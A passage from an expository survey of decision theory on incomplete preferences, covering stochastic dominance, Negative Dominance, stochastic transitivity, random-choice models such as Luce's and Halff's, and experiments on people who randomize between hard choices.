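| Plain | A (6, 2) | B (2, 6) |
| Improved | B+ (2.1, 6.1) | A+ (6.1, 2.1) |

The improved ticket gives her the same chance of each job, and each job is better. Yet she will have no preference between B+ and A if the coin lands heads, or between A+ and B if it lands tails. Must she prefer the improved ticket?

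A set of utilities implies that she must prefer the improved ticket, because its expected income is 4.1 and the plain ticket's is 4, and the same goes for free time. Stochastic dominance, a principle that most decision theorists accept, gives the same answer. It requires her to prefer one lottery to another if, for every outcome, the first lottery is at least as likely as the second to bring something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so. The principle rests on the idea that only the prizes and their probabilities matter, so it makes no difference which side of the coin brings which prize.

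The opposing argument considers heads and tails separately. She knows that, however the coin lands, she will not prefer the improved ticket's outcome to the other ticket's once she has all the facts. It seems odd for reason to require a preference now that she is certain to lack when she knows more. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends the view that she may take either ticket. If the point of choosing well is to get outcomes one prefers, the improved ticket won't help her do that.

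In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) deny that we may always defer to our better-informed selves. Suppose one ticket gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. Someone choosing between them should be indifferent before the toss, even though she knows she won't be indifferent afterward, because one ticket will have turned out better. So a defender of deference has to explain why the chooser may adopt her future lack of preference but not her future lack of indifference.

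They also answer the point about outcomes. She cares about jobs for their income and free time, and each can be added up across the two sides of the coin. With the improved ticket, she earns 3.9 less than with the plain one if the coin lands heads, and 4.1 more if it lands tails. She gets 4.1 more free time on heads and 3.9 less on tails. In total, the improved ticket is slightly better for both income and free time, and it is hard to see what else about the jobs could count in favor of the plain one.

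Judging lotteries only by their prizes and probabilities can require people to take an option that is no better than the alternative and might be worse, an objection Ryan Doody raises in *Parity, prospects, and predominance* (2019). Three tickets with three equally likely states illustrate the problem.

| Ticket | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B | A |
| Y | A | A+ | B |
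| Z | B | A | A+ |

X is better than Y in state 1, and she has no preference in the other two states. If someone slightly improves the A+ and the B on ticket Y, stochastic dominance requires her to prefer the improved Y, although X may well turn out better and can't turn out worse. But if X's advantage in state 1 were enough to make her prefer it to the original Y, the same reasoning would make her prefer Y to Z and Z to X, which is a cycle. Doody claims only that she may choose X, not that she must prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson reply that his reasons for thinking she may choose X are equally reasons for thinking she must prefer it.

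They also argue for the improved ticket directly. A swapped version of the plain ticket gives B on heads and A on tails, and the improved ticket beats it either way. If she is indifferent between the plain and swapped tickets, then by transitivity she must prefer the improved ticket to the plain one. Someone could object that she has a gap here too, and is not indifferent. To rule this out, Francis and Gustafsson use four lotteries and an outcome that is worse in every respect, such as the bad offer D.

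| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D |
| 2 | D | B | A |
| 3 | B | D | A |
| 4 | B | A | D |

Lotteries 1 and 2 differ only in which state brings A and which brings D. A is better than D on both values, so incomparability plays no part, and it seems she should be indifferent between the lotteries. Lotteries 2 and 3 swap only B and D, and lotteries 3 and 4 only A and D, so she should be indifferent between the lotteries in each of these pairs too. By transitivity, she should then be indifferent between lotteries 1 and 4. Both bring D in state 3, and under the sure-thing principle she should ignore states where two lotteries have the same prize. She should therefore be indifferent between A in state 1 with B in state 2 and the reverse, which is the choice between the plain and swapped tickets.

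A critic can still reject the first step, but would then have to care which state brings a good job and which a bad one, even when the jobs are easy to compare. That is a lot to accept in order to defend keeping the plain ticket. Hare also concludes that she should take the improved ticket.

### A lottery and a sure offer

In Hare's case, the chooser prefers a prize on the improved ticket, A+, to a prize on the plain ticket, A, though the two come up on different sides of the coin. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) presents a puzzle with no such preference, in which Mira loves marbles and matchsticks for very different reasons.

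Suppose a worker can choose between a job that gives her (4, 4), an income of 4 and free time of 4, and a fair coin flip between two other jobs, (10, 0) and (0, 10). The coin flip averages (5, 5), so if income and free time are used as a set of utilities, both rank it above (4, 4). But she will end up with only one of the two jobs, and she prefers neither to (4, 4).

This objection rests on Negative Dominance, the principle that a person prefers one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. The principle is uncontroversial for complete preferences, where it implies that one lottery is at least as good as another if its worst prize is at least as good as the other's best. It is also weaker than the argument for keeping the plain ticket, because it allows comparisons between prizes on different sides of the coin, and so it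 is compatible with stochastic dominance.

Lederman proved that Negative Dominance conflicts with a short list of other axioms. Outcomes are pairs of real numbers (x, y), lotteries have finitely many prizes, and weak preference is transitive and ranks everything at least as high as itself. The axioms are:

- *Pareto.* If x ≥ x′ and y ≥ y′, then (x, y) ≽ (x′, y′).
- *Converse Pareto.* If (x, y) ≽ (x′, y′), then x ≥ x′ and y ≥ y′.
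- *Unidimensional Expectations.* If the prizes of a lottery differ on at most one dimension, the lottery is exactly as good as its average.
- *Independence.* For any lottery h and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1, f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h.
- *Negative Dominance.* If f ≻ g, then o ≻ o′ for some possible prize o of f and some possible prize o′ of g.

No preference can satisfy all five. The proof is easy to follow with numbers around (4, 4):

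1. A coin flip between (0, 4) and (8, 4) varies only in income and averages (4, 4), so it is exactly as good as (4, 4). The same is true of a coin flip between (4, 0) and (4, 8), which varies only in free time.
2. By Independence, a lottery that gives each of these four prizes a chance of one in four is also exactly as good as (4, 4).
3. Now improve (0, 4) to (0, 8) and (4, 0) to (8, 0). By Independence again, she prefers the new lottery to (4, 4).
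4. Two of its prizes, (0, 8) and (4, 8), differ only in income and average (2, 8). The other two, (8, 0) and (8, 4), differ only in free time and average (8, 2). So the new lottery is exactly as good as a coin flip between (2, 8) and (8, 2).
5. She therefore prefers this coin flip to (4, 4). By Converse Pareto she prefers neither (2, 8) nor (8, 2) to (4, 4), which violates Negative Dominance.

The proof needs only the two preference gaps in its last step, so Converse Pareto can be weakened. That assumption may seem too strong, since it means that no gain in income, however large, can make up for the slightest loss of free time. Suppose instead that she would give up a unit of one value only for three or more units of the other. Moving from (4, 4) to (8, 2) gains her only two units of income for each unit of free time, so she still has no preference and the contradiction remains. The conflict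 also remains when Lederman replaces Unidimensional Expectations with weaker assumptions that allow for risk aversion and for caring less about each extra unit.

We could still give up Independence, Negative Dominance, or incompleteness itself. Lederman explores giving up Independence, and describes a theory on which a lottery is exactly as good as its average prize whenever all its prizes are comparable with each other. He proves that this theory is consistent with both Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance. It implies that a coin flip between (0, 4) and (8, 4) is exactly as good as (4, 4), and so is one between (4, 0) and (4, 8). Strangely, though, tossing another coin to decide between these two flips gives a lottery that is not exactly as good as (4, 4). People who reject Independence usually do so because they value security, and Lederman doesn't see how that could explain this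 case. He also hasn't found a simple utility function, or set of them, that represents such preferences.

Preferences represented by a set of utilities always satisfy Independence, so they violate Negative Dominance when the utilities are income and free time. Negative Dominance can hold with other sets. Suppose we add a third utility that is 1 if an offer scores at least 4 on both values and 0 otherwise. Her preferences among sure offers stay the same, but she no longer prefers the coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) to (4, 4), because the coin flip has an expected score of 0 on the new utility and (4, 4) scores 1. Lederman uses a large set of such utilities to show that representing preferences by a set of utilities does not by itself conflict with Negative Dominance. But Unidimensional Expectations then fails, because she would also prefer (4, 4) to a coin flip between (2, 4) and (6,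 4). Her preferences among sure offers therefore don't determine which utilities to use when there is risk.

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance and give a counterexample. A new employee can have $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation, or a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin flip averages $150,000 and 30 days. If she values money and vacation linearly, she would presumably prefer the sure package, which is better on average in both respects. She might do so even though she doesn't prefer it to either of the other two packages on its own. Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance puts too much weight on overall rankings and neglects the reasons for them. Their example is convincing because we can say exactly how the sure package is better than the coin flip, by $10,000 and five days of vacation on average.

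### A case for completeness

In *Share the Sugar* (2024), later renamed *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears treat such conflicts as evidence against incomparability itself. Their argument is about which lives and outcomes are better, and it involves more than one person. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so even if we slightly improve the artist's life. A coin flip will decide the careers of Patricia and a second person, Paul.

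| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patricia artist, Paul banker | Patricia banker, Paul artist |
| 2 | both artists, with slightly better lives | both bankers |

Lottery 2 seems better for each of them. Patricia has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but in lottery 2 her life as an artist would be slightly better, and the same is true of Paul. Under the principle of Personal Good used in *Share the Sugar*, a lottery is better overall if it gives some people stochastically better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, as long as it doesn't change anyone's chance of existing. Yet no outcome of lottery 2 is better than any outcome of lottery 1, because each comparison involves swapping an artist's life for a banker's. Negative Dominance therefore implies that lottery 2 is not better. If we accept both principles, the two lives can't be incomparable.

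The argument doesn't depend on people valuing income or anything else linearly. It also applies beyond careers. If we replace the banker's life with never existing, the argument counts against the view, popular in population ethics, that adding a person to the world can make it neither better nor worse nor equally good.

Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge ways to resist their argument. It seems backwards to use principles about lotteries to decide whether two lives are comparable, since the value of lotteries presumably depends on the value of lives. The two principles also conflict when everything is comparable, if there is no limit on how many people might exist. In one such lottery, everyone who might exist has a two-in-three chance of a good life if they do exist, yet bad lives outnumber good ones by one in every outcome. Swapping the good and bad lives makes the lottery worse for each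 person but guarantees a better total. So at least one of the principles fails in some cases. Egalitarians already have reasons to doubt Personal Good because it ignores how equal people's lives turn out to be, but those reasons are unrelated to incomparability.

Tarsney and colleagues think the natural move for a defender of incomparability is to replace Negative Dominance with a weaker version. Under this version, one lottery can be better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the rankings, some prize of the first is better than some prize of the second, though not necessarily the same prize each time. The coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) passes this test against (4, 4) if completing her ranking means choosing a weight for income. When income counts for at least half, (10, 0) scores 5 or more, and otherwise (0, 10) does, so one of them always beats (4, 4), which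 scores 4 on any weighting. Levi's rule drops the mediocre offer C for the same reason.

This reply suits those who, like Broome, think that incomparability is vagueness between exact rankings. Someone who believes that no exact ranking is even a candidate for the truth can't appeal to completions so easily, and does better with Francis and Gustafsson's point that income and free time each favour the coin flip. Schoenfield and others who let the job seeker keep the plain ticket have a harder problem, because their principle, which compares tickets separately for heads and for tails, implies Negative Dominance. They can't keep the principle and reject Negative Dominance. Defenders of incomplete preferences are in a more comfortable position if they take the improved ticket, prefer the coin flip to (4, 4), and accept that a lottery can be better than a sure thing even when none of its prizes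 is.

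## What happens when a person picks at random between incomparable options?

The job seeker cannot rank A against B, but she may have to take one of them if both offers expire on Friday. Suppose she picks at random in such cases, and that she is a freelancer who faces the same three offers every month. An observer could then look at her preferences among A+, A and B, which consist only of A+ ≻ A; at a single choice, such as taking A one month; or at the record of how often she took each option from each pair. Her preferences can stay fixed while her choices vary, and the record can violate axioms that her preferences satisfy.

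Say she picks by weighing income against free time with whatever weight comes to mind. Let w again be the weight on income and 1 − w the weight on free time, and let her draw w afresh each month, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. We can reuse the weighted scores from the discussion of vagueness to work out how often each offer wins:

- A+ beats A at every weight, so it always wins.
- A beats B when w is above 0.5, which happens half the time.
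- A+ beats B when w is above 0.4875, which has a probability of 0.5125.

She uses the weight only to pick an option. She doesn't believe in March that income matters most and in April that free time does. Someone who did believe that would have complete preferences that kept changing, but the record of her choices would be the same.

The usual rule of revealed preference counts each choice as a strict preference. If a person repeatedly picks at random between incomparable options A and B, after a few months the record will probably contain both "A over B" and "B over A", which violates asymmetry. Her actual preferences don't violate it, because she prefers neither option. The violation comes from the rule, and an observer could try two others.

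| The observer infers x ≻ y if she took x over y | Inferred preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| at least once | A+ ≻ A, A ≻ B, B ≻ A, A+ ≻ B, B ≻ A+ | breaks asymmetry |
| more than half the time | A+ ≻ A, A+ ≻ B | A+ on top, A and B tied |
| every time | A+ ≻ A | matches her preferences |

The "more than half" rule produces a ranking that she doesn't hold, even though it satisfies all the axioms. That ranking also depends on how she picks. If she drew two weights each month and used the larger, A would beat B 75% of the time, and the observer would conclude that she prefers A. The "every time" rule describes her preferences correctly, but it is fragile. If she once takes A over A+ by mistake, the observer will no longer infer her only preference, which is for A+ over A. In a short record, she may also pick one option every time by luck.

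### Three kinds of stochastic transitivity

Write P(x, y) for the probability that she takes x when she must choose between x and y. Because the choice is forced, P(x, y) and P(y, x) add up to 1. Theorists have three ways of carrying transitivity over to such probabilities. All of them apply when P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least ½, and they differ in what they require of P(x, z):

- *Weak stochastic transitivity:* P(x, z) is at least ½.
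- *Moderate stochastic transitivity:* P(x, z) is at least the smaller of P(x, y) and P(y, z).
- *Strong stochastic transitivity:* P(x, z) is at least the larger of the two.

If a person chooses x over y 60% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires them to choose x over z at least 50% of the time, the moderate form at least 60%, and the strong form at least 80%. The strong form therefore implies the moderate form, which implies the weak one. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses a slightly stricter moderate form, in which the probability of choosing x over z must exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal. No finite amount of data could distinguish the two versions of the moderate form.

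The freelancer's record violates only the strong form. A+ beats A with probability 1 and A beats B with probability 0.5, so the strong form requires A+ to beat B every time, but A+ beats B with probability only 0.5125. The moderate form requires a probability of only 0.5. The other chain, from A+ to B to A, has probabilities 0.5125 and 0.5, and it satisfies both forms because A+ always beats A.

Tossing a fair coin whenever she has no preference is worse than using a random weight, because it violates even the weak form. She picks A over B half the time and B over A+ half the time, so the weak form requires her to pick A over A+ at least half the time, which she never does. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, defend this behaviour with an example from Amos Tversky. A New Yorker torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome tosses a coin, and would still toss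 it if Paris came with a $1 discount, although she would certainly choose the discounted Paris trip over the full-price one. They see nothing irrational in this, and it is hard to disagree. They therefore define "almost" weak and "almost" moderate forms, which apply only when the first two probabilities are strictly above ½, and the coin tosser satisfies both. In practice, the difference between the coin and the random weight is tiny. An observer would need about 6,400 choices between A+ and B for 0.5125 to be two standard errors from 0.5.

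### Why two values never break the moderate form

The random weight satisfies the moderate form for any offers scored on two values. The proof treats the weights as points on a line from 0 to 1. As the weight w moves along the line, the gap between two offers' scores changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. Either one offer scores higher at every weight, or the higher scorer changes at a threshold. The weights at which x beats y therefore form a single stretch starting at one end of the line, and the length of that stretch is P(x, y).

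Suppose P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least ½. At any weight where x beats y and y beats z, x also beats z.

1. If the two stretches start at the same end, the shorter one lies inside the longer. x beats z throughout the shorter one, so P(x, z) is at least the smaller probability.

2. If they start at opposite ends, they overlap or at least touch, because each covers half the line or more. Suppose they overlap. x beats z on the overlap, and the weights at which x beats z also form a stretch from one end. A stretch that starts at one end and takes in the whole overlap must contain one of the two original stretches entirely. So P(x, z) is again at least the smaller probability.

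3. If they only touch, they do so at 0.5, where all three offers tie. Then x and z also split the line at 0.5, or have identical scores and leave her with a toss-up. Either way P(x, z) is ½, as are the other two.

The weights don't have to be uniformly distributed, but their distribution can't have a gap in the middle. If someone tosses a coin to decide whether to consider only income or only free time, her weight is always 0 or 1, which leaves such a gap. She chooses among A, A+ and B with the same probabilities as someone who tosses a coin between the incomparable options themselves, so she breaks the weak form too.

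### Three values and a cycle

With a third value, the weights no longer lie on a single line, and the weak form can fail by a wide margin. An example is the three flats from the earlier discussion of majority rule, with scores that match their order on each count.

| Flat | Rent | Distance | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The majority rule produced a cycle of preferences. Suppose instead that someone prefers one flat to another only if it is better on all three values. She has no preferences among these flats, so she has no cycle. When she has to choose, she picks one of the three values at random and goes by that. As before, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a on two values each, so she picks a over b, b over c and c over a two times in three. The weak form requires her to pick a over c at least half the time, but she does so only a third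 of the time. An observer using the "more than half" rule would conclude that she has the same cyclic preferences as someone who follows the majority rule.

The cycle persists, though it is weaker, if she weighs all three values instead of going to the extreme of picking just one. Suppose she draws a set of three weights at random, with all combinations equally likely. Then a beats b whenever the weight on light is below a third, which has a probability of 5/9. By symmetry, b beats c and c beats a with the same probability. For anyone who draws a ranking at random and follows it, these three probabilities can't all exceed 2/3. A single ranking can contain at most two of the steps "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so the probabilities add up to at most 2.

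In a *random utility model*, a person draws a ranking at random and follows it. Most statistical work on consumer choice relies on such a model. He and Natenzon use the same cycle to show that choices in these models can break the weak form. This may also happen in practice. In pooled data from two experiments with 26 subjects, Ok and Tserenjigmid found four who broke the weak form, and seven who broke the moderate form, in ways that a random utility model could explain.

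### Debreu, Savage and Tversky on one-scale models

The simplest models of random choice give each option a number, u. The probability that a person picks x over y depends only on u(x) and u(y), and it rises with u(x) and falls with u(y). In the best-known version, which Luce proposed in 1959, every u is positive and the probability is u(x) / (u(x) + u(y)). The Bradley–Terry model, which AI developers use to learn from human comparisons, has the same formula.

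No one-scale model can describe the freelancer's choices. The freelancer chooses A over B half the time, so the model must give A and B the same number. A+ would then be chosen over B as often as over A, but the freelancer chooses A+ over A every time and over B barely more than half the time. Tversky and J. Edward Russo proved in 1969 that, leaving aside probabilities of 0 and 1, the one-scale models are exactly those that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

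The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an early critic, described the problem in 1958 using bundles of goods that involve several hard trade-offs. Leonard Savage illustrated it with a story, which He and Natenzon retell. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell, and the child still hesitates. When an impatient parent makes the child choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell. Tversky's 1972 example of trips to Paris and Rome has the same structure.

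In a 1960 review of Luce's book, Gérard Debreu objected to how Luce's model handles choices among three options. Suppose someone chooses a recording of Debussy's quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. He chooses it just as often over a second recording of the symphony under another conductor, and he is equally likely to choose either Beethoven recording over the other. In Luce's model, the three recordings then have scores in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2, so he chooses Debussy only 3/7 of the time when offered all three. Under the model, adding a second recording of the same symphony therefore makes him choose Beethoven more often than Debussy, although he usually chooses Debussy over either Beethoven recording alone.

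Experiments support the critics. Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. The inmates chose a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time over one of similar shape, but only 67% of the time over one of a different shape. The two smaller rectangles had equal areas, and inmates comparing them chose each equally often. Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan found a similar pattern in 2015 when female túngara frogs chose between male calls. The frogs chose one call over a second in 63% of trials, the second over a third in 84%, and the first over the third in only 69%.

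These results count against one-scale models, but they don't establish incomparability. Rectangles have definite areas, so any two can be compared in size, and the inmates only found some pairs harder to judge than others. We should expect violations of the strong form when options are incomparable, but also when a comparison has a right answer that is hard to find.

### Moderate utility

He and Natenzon study a model that keeps a single utility but adds a measure of how different two options are:

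P(x, y) = F( (u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y) )

Here u is a utility function, F is an increasing function with F(−r) = 1 − F(r), and d is a distance. This means that d is symmetric, positive for any two different options, and satisfies the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third option is never shorter than the direct route. The psychologist Henry Halff proposed the formula in 1976. For a given gap in utility, the further apart two options are, the closer the choice between them is to 50–50.

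He and Natenzon prove that the probabilities over a finite set of options fit this formula if and only if they satisfy the stricter version of the moderate form. To see that the formula implies the moderate form, suppose x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, and let m be the smaller of the two ratios of utility gap to distance. Then u(x) − u(y) is at least m·d(x, y), and u(y) − u(z) is at least m·d(y, z). Adding these inequalities shows that u(x) − u(z) is at least m·(d(x, y) + d(y, z)), which is at least m·d(x, z) by the triangle inequality. The ratio for x and z is therefore at least m, which gives the moderate form (ruling out the borderline case takes one more line). To prove the converse, they construct a suitable u and d from the probabilities. If d need not satisfy the triangle inequality, the formula fits exactly the probabilities that satisfy the weak form.

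The freelancer's record fits the formula neatly. If one offer leads another by g on one value and trails by l on the other, it wins with probability g / (g + l). We can rewrite this as

½ + ½ · (g − l) / (g + l).

The numerator g − l is the difference between the offers' totals, and g + l is the distance between them, measured as the sum of the gaps on both values. So u is income plus free time, d is this distance, and F(r) is ½ + r/2. A+ and B have totals of 8.2 and 8 and are 8 apart, so the person picks A+ over B with probability ½ + ½ · 0.2/8 = 0.5125. A+ and A have the same difference in totals but are only 0.2 apart, so the person always picks A+ over A.

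This helps with predicting the freelancer's choices but is a problem for learning her preferences. The utilities are again the totals 8, 8 and 8.2, which misdescribe her preferences. Someone who really did care about the total, but judged it less reliably the less alike two offers were, would have the same record of choices. An AI assistant that modelled the freelancer this way would treat her changing weights as noise around a ranking that she doesn't have.

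Giving up the strong form also makes the choice probabilities harder to estimate from noisy comparisons, even though the moderate form still restricts choices a good deal. By He and Natenzon's count, the moderate form allows four of the six orderings of the choice probabilities that the weak form allows with three options, and fewer than one in 17 with five options. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under the strong form, the error of the best possible estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of options n grows. Under the moderate form, no method can get the worst-case error below a fixed level. Statisticians therefore have a practical reason to assume the strong form, even though incomparable options violate it.

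### Indifference, indecisiveness or experimentation?

An observer can learn more by seeing choices from larger menus as well as from pairs. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) consider how often a person chooses each option from every possible menu, and devise a separate test for each of three explanations of random choice, namely indifference, indecisiveness and experimentation.

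- *Indifference.* There is a complete and transitive preference such that she sometimes takes an option from a menu exactly when it is at least as good as everything else there.
- *Indecisiveness.* There is a transitive preference, possibly incomplete, such that she sometimes takes an option exactly when it is maximal, meaning that she prefers nothing else on the menu to it.
- *Experimentation.* There is a complete and transitive preference such that her most frequent choices are the best options, and she never takes a worse option more often than a better one. If she consistently takes one option more often than another, she must also rank it higher.

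The second test requires a way to tell indifference from incomparability. Ok and Tserenjigmid count two options as equal only if they compare in the same way with every third option. This is a version of the small improvement test and, like the original, it requires a third option. If A and B were the only options, they would count as equal.

With the random weight, the freelancer never takes A when A+ is available, and takes either A or B when those are the only options. She therefore fails the indifference test, by the small improvement argument. She passes the indecisiveness test because the options she might choose from any menu are exactly the maximal ones. One of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples has this pattern, and they also interpret it as indecisiveness.

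But she also passes the test for experimentation, with A+ ranked first and A and B tied below it. This would mean she knows that A+ is the best offer and takes B almost half the time just to try it out. That is far-fetched, but the test depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. If she tossed a fair coin between A+ and B instead, lowering her probability of choosing A+ from 0.5125 to 0.5, she would fail the test, because it would require A, B and A+ to be tied and she always chooses A+ over A.

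The test for indecisiveness gives a more troubling result when she chooses among A, B and the mediocre compromise C, which scores 3 on both values. C beats A when the weight on income is below 0.25 and beats B when it is above 0.75, so she sometimes chooses C when it is paired with either one. She never chooses C from all three, because it is not the best of them at any weight. But C is maximal, so she fails the test, even though she picks at random only because she is undecided. The test assumes that an undecided person has some chance of choosing each maximal option, but someone who draws a weight and follows it will never choose the compromise from all three, as Levi's rule requires.

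| Options and way of picking | Indifference | Indecisiveness | Experimentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+, A, B; random weight | fails | passes | passes |
| A+, A, B; fair coin | fails | passes | fails |
| A, B, C; random weight | fails | fails | passes |
| Flats a, b, c; one value at random | passes | passes | passes |

In every row, the chooser prefers one option to another only if it is better on all the values, and picks at random when she has no preference. The results still differ between rows. The choices among flats pass every test because the chooser takes each flat from every menu at least some of the time, and any such record passes the first test automatically. Another of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples shows that she would fail the experimentation test if she picked rent, distance and light with probabilities of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9.

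The indecisiveness test can also give a false positive. Suppose three options have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and each time a person chooses, she misjudges each utility by 0.7 in either direction. She sometimes takes the first over the second and the second over the third, but never the first over the third. This matches the pattern of A, B and A+, so she passes the test even though she has a complete ranking and merely makes mistakes. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that everyone who adds random errors from the same bounded range to a fixed utility will pass, and that the inferred preference is one of Luce's, in which differences below a threshold don't count. In the job example, adding the offer B+ would distinguish indecisiveness from such mistakes, because no single scale with a threshold can fit all four offers.

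They acknowledge that passing a test is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be right. In one of their examples, a person who takes x over y 99% of the time still passes as indifferent. The tests are more useful for ruling explanations out, but even then the compromise C is a reason for caution.

Observing more choices of the same kind may not show whether a person's preferences are transitive. In *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) compare two explanations of how choice probabilities respond when the values of the options change. In one, an option's appeal depends on what else is on the menu, so preferences may be nontransitive. In the other, each option has its own fixed value, and the person sets the probability of choosing each option to maximise average value minus a cost that depends on those probabilities. They prove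 that the two explanations fit exactly the same choices under a condition which ensures, among other things, that raising an option's value never makes it less likely to be chosen. They suggest looking at other evidence, such as how long people take to decide.

### Is it irrational to choose this way?

In their 2023 paper, Ok and Tserenjigmid also measure how rational a record of choices is. For each cut-off between 0 and 1, they treat an option as acceptable if its probability of being chosen is at least that fraction of the most popular option's. They then check whether some transitive preference, possibly incomplete, explains the acceptable options on every menu. The score is the share of cut-offs for which such a preference exists. The freelancer scores 1, the maximum, whether she uses a random weight or a coin. If they had required complete preferences, the coin tosser would have been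 rated at least as irrational as anyone else, which they call absurd.

The person choosing among flats scores only ½, because her choices form a cycle at every cut-off above ½. Ok and Tserenjigmid would defend the low score. They compare random utility models to a politician who acts as a staunch Republican or a committed socialist on the same issues, depending on a coin toss, and they doubt that anyone would call this rational. But if the flat hunter had drawn lots with equal chances, she would have scored 1 with the same preferences. The score therefore measures how consistent her way of picking is, and a low score is no evidence that her preferences are at fault. Picking afresh each time can still leave her worse off if one choice leads to the next, since she might swap A+ for B and later B for A.

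### One undecided person or many decided ones

Researchers rarely have enough repeated choices from any one person, so they usually pool the choices of many people. The pooled record can be identical to the freelancer's even when nobody in the group is undecided. If each person has complete preferences and a fixed weight, and the weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then everyone chooses A+ over A, half choose A over B, and 51.25% choose A+ over B.

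*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si 2026) shows that a violation of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't necessarily mean the options are hard to compare. In a snack experiment by John Clithero, subjects chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84%. The violation doesn't establish that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, because four groups of people, each with a fixed ranking of the snacks, would together produce exactly these figures.

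| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Si developed a statistical test that allows for such differences between people and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment on which images look alike. In both, differences between people explained the departures from the strong form better than hard comparisons did.

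Some choice data rule this explanation out. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. If everyone has a fixed ranking, at least 80% of people must rank A above B and B above C, so A should beat C at least 80% of the time. Si shows that these figures are still impossible if each person also chooses randomly according to a one-scale model. The same arithmetic rules out a single person who draws a weight each time and chooses by it, because each of her choices also follows some ranking. Only a model in which A and C are especially hard to compare can fit the figures, and it must violate the moderate form of transitivity.

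## Do people have incomplete preferences?

When people have to choose between two options, they pick one whether they prefer it, find the two equal or cannot rank them. Evidence of incomplete preferences therefore has to come from other behavior. Researchers have used five main signs, each of which has rival explanations.

| Sign | Why it suggests incomparability | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
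| Deferring a choice at a cost | She would rather pay than choose now | She wants more time, or doesn't want to think |
| Selecting several options | None stands out as best | They are exactly equal |
| Paying for a coin toss | If the options were equal, she could take either for free | She likes the mixture better than either option |
| Switching when a question comes back | She has no stable ranking | Slips, changing tastes, indifference, hedging |
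| Remaining undecided after a small improvement | The options were not equal | She didn't notice the improvement, or likes to hedge |

In most of these experiments, participants know that the experimenter will pay them for only one decision, picked at random at the end. This gives them a reason to answer carefully and stops them from collecting a portfolio of lotteries.

### Switching on purpose

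Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of lotteries. Each lottery paid tokens, worth 5 cents each, according to the roll of a four-sided die. One lottery was clearly better in six of the pairs, but the choice was hard in the other four. In one of the hard pairs, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, and the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two.

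The students first saw each pair several times, far apart and without warning, and 90% of them chose differently at least once. Noise or a change of mood could explain that. Agranov and Ortoleva then told the students that they would see seven of the pairs again, three times in a row. Even so, 71% switched, almost always on the hard pairs. They took a median of 7 seconds to choose when a hard pair first appeared but only 2 seconds on each repeat, barely enough time to move the mouse, so they were probably not reconsidering. Of the 52 switchers whose explanations two coders classified the same way, 41 had switched deliberately, and only one had done so out of indifference.

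The behaviour also appears with larger stakes and in choices other than lotteries. When Agranov and Ortoleva raised the stakes tenfold for another group, half of the 26 students switched. In other groups, 34% of 47 students switched when choosing between payments at different dates, and 42% of 57 switched when dividing money among three people.

In the first part of the main experiment, students could also pay one token to have a computer toss a coin between the lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. An indifferent student should refuse to pay, since she could pick either lottery for free. But only one of the 61 decisions counted, so the fee came to less than a tenth of a cent on average, which makes this weak evidence against indifference.

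Of the students who had switched deliberately, about 70% mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the lotteries when explaining why, which suggests that they were hedging. A person can want to hedge even if her preferences are complete. Suppose the job seeker ranked every option by the lower of its two averages, income or free time. Offers A (6, 2) and B (2, 6) would each score 2, but a coin toss between them would average 4 on both and so score 4, and she would gladly pay for the toss.

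Expected utility theory never values a coin toss between two options above both of them. Someone who strictly prefers the toss therefore can't both have complete preferences and follow expected utility theory, but her choice doesn't show which of the two fails. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) accept both explanations. They also mention early results in which the people who liked randomising over gains disliked it over losses, which is hard to explain if people randomise only because they can't compare the options.

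### Ruling out hedging

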